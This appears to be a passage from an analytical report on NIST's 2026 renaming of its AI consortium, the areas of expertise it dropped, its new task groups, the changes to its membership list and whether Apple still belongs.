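NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and invited new members. NIST said the new name reflected broader goals, including AI-enabled science and wider use of American AI technology. NIST (2026) cited a 2020 law on AI research, Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan as authority for the change.

FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing move away from safety, and The National led its report with the removal of the word "safety". NIST's texts give some support to FedScoop's interpretation.

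In the announcement, deputy director Craig Burkhardt said NIST was expanding its measurement work "to encourage more extraordinary AI technological innovations". He reused a sentence from the 2023 call for members almost word for word, but left out the three aims that NIST had listed before innovation: managing the broad risks of AI, helping to protect "the public and our planet", and reducing market uncertainties.

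The skills NIST wants from members have changed too. The 2023 call lists 17 areas of expertise, while the application page that NIST updated in October 2026 lists 11. NIST removed seven:

- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- red-teaming
- human-AI teaming and interaction
- socio-technical methods, which study AI together with the people and institutions that use it.

It added one, security vulnerabilities. The other ten are essentially the same, and include metrology, governance, testing, explainability, workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis.

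The most important deletions are fairness, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which are established research fields with no obvious replacement on the new list. "Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are broad labels, and a specialist in testing could still apply under another heading. Much of red-teaming could fit under security vulnerabilities. The consortium has therefore moved much further from studying how AI affects people than from studying attacks and dangerous capabilities.

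In the 2023 call, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The corresponding sentence on the 2026 page also omits those words, which affects what outsiders can learn. On that page, NIST says it will make the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes available to members.

### Why the page says "super intelligence"

Most of the 11 areas now have "super intelligence" in their names where the 2023 list had "AI", as in "Super Intelligence Metrology". In the field, the term usually means machines that outperform humans at everything, but the new wording does not mean that the consortium has turned to such machines.

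On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to agencies' websites, reports, letters and other non-statutory documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also concluded that the order left legal definitions unchanged for now.

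NIST modified its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. The consortium's application page uses the new term for the areas of expertise but keeps "NIST AI Consortium" in the title, and the form still asks applicants about their "AI expertise". Giella found similar mixtures of old and new terms at the State Department and the Department of Energy.

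### The six task groups

NIST replaced the five working groups of 2024 with six task groups. It describes only the chemical and biological security group as a restart of earlier work, so the other matches in the table are approximate, based on the groups' subjects.

| Task group | Work | Closest earlier working group |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation zero drafts | Draft standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Capability evaluations |
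| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Build tools for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI | Generative AI risk management |
| AI evaluation and measurement methods | Identify the main gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Capability evaluations |
| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Red-teaming, in part |
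| AI documentation cards | Write standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Generative AI risk management, loosely |
| Chemical and biological security | Share methods for measuring AI capabilities relevant to these fields | Capability evaluations, and safety and security |

A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST prepares with outside input and then gives to the private bodies that write standards. Members can therefore influence a future standard fairly directly, although those bodies can still change the text. By March 2026, NIST had published outlines of zero drafts on testing and on documenting datasets and models, so at least two of the task groups brought members into projects that NIST had already begun.

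BENGAL is a joint effort with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to make large language models more useful to intelligence analysts. Its subjects are somewhat at odds with the administration's other instructions. Misinformation is one of the problems the group is supposed to tackle, but in the Action Plan the White House told NIST to remove references to it from the AI Risk Management Framework. The group's name also still includes the word "bias."

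The 2024 working group on synthetic content has no clear successor in the consortium, but NIST continues to work on the subject elsewhere. For example, NIST described a project to help forensic examiners assess deepfakes. It also described an automated red-teaming system that CAISI had built to find attacks on AI models.

NIST has not published the membership of the task groups, so Apple could be in any of them. Documentation cards and leaks of sensitive information are relevant to a company that puts AI on people's phones, but that does not show that Apple chose either.

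### Did work resume in August 2026?

In its July 2026 FAQs, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests they had largely stopped. But the Federal Register notice of 29 May describes the consortium's research as "ongoing". Some projects may have continued on a small scale, or the notice may have used standard language for a contract still in force.

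There is no public confirmation that the work resumed on time. NIST has not announced a meeting of the new task groups or a publication from them. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which assessed progress up to 27 August, discusses CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models but not the consortium. However, the review discusses only some of the plan's 103 recommendations at any length.

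NIST updated the member list and the application page on 20 October, so it was still running the consortium and seeking members. Meetings may also have taken place without publicity, since NIST now promises details of the consortium's activities only to members.

Paperwork may have caused some delay. A company that wanted to add participants had to wait for the current round of contract amendments to finish, then obtain a separate amendment naming them. They could not take part until NIST returned the completed document. If Apple's original participants had changed jobs since 2024, their replacements would have faced the same wait.

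### Has Apple renewed its membership?

Existing members did not have to apply again, but NIST's announcement said they "must sign an amendment" accepting the changes. The Federal Register notice said only that they "may be asked" to sign. By late July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members whose agreements were still active.

The October list has 190 entries, including the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The number of entries doesn't exactly match the number of members, because Duquesne University and the state universities at Albany and Buffalo each appear twice, and one entry seems to combine the health insurer Kaiser and the accounting firm KPMG. Still, the total is about 100 lower than the figure of more than 290 that NIST gave in March.

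Roughly 90 of the 225 entries on NIST's original February 2024 list have no clear counterpart on the new list. The missing organisations include Hugging Face, Databricks, Stability AI, Stanford, Princeton, Visa and Pfizer. Some may have merged or closed, and others may have left before the amendment existed, since members could withdraw on 30 days' notice.

Some civil society groups have left the consortium, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and UnidosUS, but so have Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology remain, and the Future of Life Institute, absent in 2024, is now a member. This mix suggests that the departures were not mainly a protest against the new direction. Many organisations may have decided that the consortium was not worth the fee and the paperwork.

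NIST most likely shortened the list by removing members that had not signed the new terms. Several entries look like names taken from contracts, such as "Anthropic / Anthropic PBC" and "Danaher Corporation (formerly DH Diagnostics LLC)". NIST had asked members to correct their legal names in the amendments, so it may have compiled the list from them. If so, Apple's presence would mean that someone with authority to bind the company had signed.

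NIST does not say that the list contains only organisations that signed, though. Some members could have stayed on it while their amendments were still in progress, and Apple's entry, which is just "Apple", does not show whether the company signed. A signed amendment would settle the question, but none from Apple has been made public.

### What Apple may say about its membership

A company may use the approved statement to say that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for the "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The company must add that NIST does not endorse any product.

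NIST adds that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the approved text. When asked whether a member could describe itself as "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn, NIST answered with the approved statement, so even that short phrase may not be allowed.

The rules make it harder for a company to use its membership as advertising. NIST has good reason to prevent that, because customers could easily mistake membership for government approval of a product. Under the same rules, Apple could use the approved statement to confirm its membership, but like any member, it would need NIST's permission to say which task group it joined or what it contributed.
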